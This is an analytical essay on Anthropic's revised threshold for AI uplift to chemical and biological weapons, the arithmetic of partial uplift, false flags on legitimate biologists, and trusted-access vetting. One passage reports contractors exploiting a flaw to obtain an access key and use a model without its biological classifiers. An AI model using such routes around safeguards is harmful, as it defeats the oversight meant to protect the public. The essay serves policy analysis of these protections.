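A company's threshold determines which causal claim it has to assess. Until 26 May 2026, Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic said the change would better track the threat it was worried about.

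Anthropic explains the new test using the example of a team that has millions of dollars and includes recent PhD graduates from leading programmes. The AI crosses the threshold if the team could use it to do work, from design to deployment, that would require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists if only the best AI models of 2023 were available. The threshold for known weapons still refers to AI that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training.

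The new wording has the advantage of specifying the people, the missing resource and the baseline. "Significantly help" left all of these open and could have covered an AI that only saved a team some time on paperwork. With the new wording, researchers could in principle compare teams that have the AI but no specialist with teams that have a specialist and only 2023 models.

But the new test is harder to meet, and it can miss real uplift. In the seven-step example, suppose one step needs a specialist whom the AI can't replace. If the AI raises the chance of success at each of the other six steps from 50% to 60%, a team that already employs a specialist becomes about three times as likely to succeed, even though the AI hasn't substituted for anyone. State programmes are among the groups most likely to have such a specialist.

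In February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet give uplift to well-resourced groups working on new weapons. By August, according to The Next Web, it reported that its models might give relevant threat actors significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold. The timing invites suspicion, and thezvi accuses the company of moving the goalposts.

Some evidence supports a more charitable reading. *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of Anthropic's assessments, indicates that the company judged Claude Mythos Preview, which came out before the change, partly by whether it could replace expert judgement. The new wording may therefore have formalised a test that Anthropic was already applying. Anthropic's protections also haven't simply followed the threshold. thezvi calls the biological filters on its strongest models draconian, while The Next Web reports that the company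 loosened the biology safeguards on another public model this year.

### Who gets the unrestricted model

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted over about eight months. All but one of the cases involved models less capable than its Fable and Mythos lines. Strict safeguards on the stronger models may have stopped attackers, but fewer people may also have had access to those models, or misuse of them may have been harder to detect.

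False flags mainly affect scientists whose work resembles misuse. In the earlier example of an AI company with 10 million users, the classifier wrongly flagged 1,000 of 20,000 biologists. If each lost a day's work, they would lose about four working years of research time in total, not counting the effect on people who stopped asking.

Trusted access reduces the number of legitimate users who are wrongly flagged by exempting approved users from some of the filters. Anthropic said in 2024 that it planned to judge applicants by their trustworthiness and the benefits of their project. If the company in the example approves 90% of the genuine biologists, the number wrongly flagged falls from 1,000 to 100. But if two of the ten misusers pose as biologists and vetting has a 90% chance of catching each of them, there is still nearly a one-in-five chance that at least one gets the exemption.

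Vetting works best against outsiders with poor cover stories. It would probably have approved the biodefence researcher whom investigators blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters. It also favours people with well-known employers, so a capable scientist at a small university in Kenya might wait months for access that a peer at Harvard gets in a week.

Access meant for approved users can also reach other people. According to The Next Web, Anthropic learned in April 2026 that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an access key and use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview without the biological classifiers that block requests. A company therefore needs to monitor trusted access after approving it, and it can log what exempt users do even when it doesn't block their requests.

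A trusted-access programme could also produce some of the missing evidence. If more scientists qualify than a company can admit at once, it could choose at random who gets access first, then compare how quickly the two groups complete their projects. This would measure how much the filters slow legitimate research, a part of the expected-loss calculation that researchers can study without waiting for an attack.
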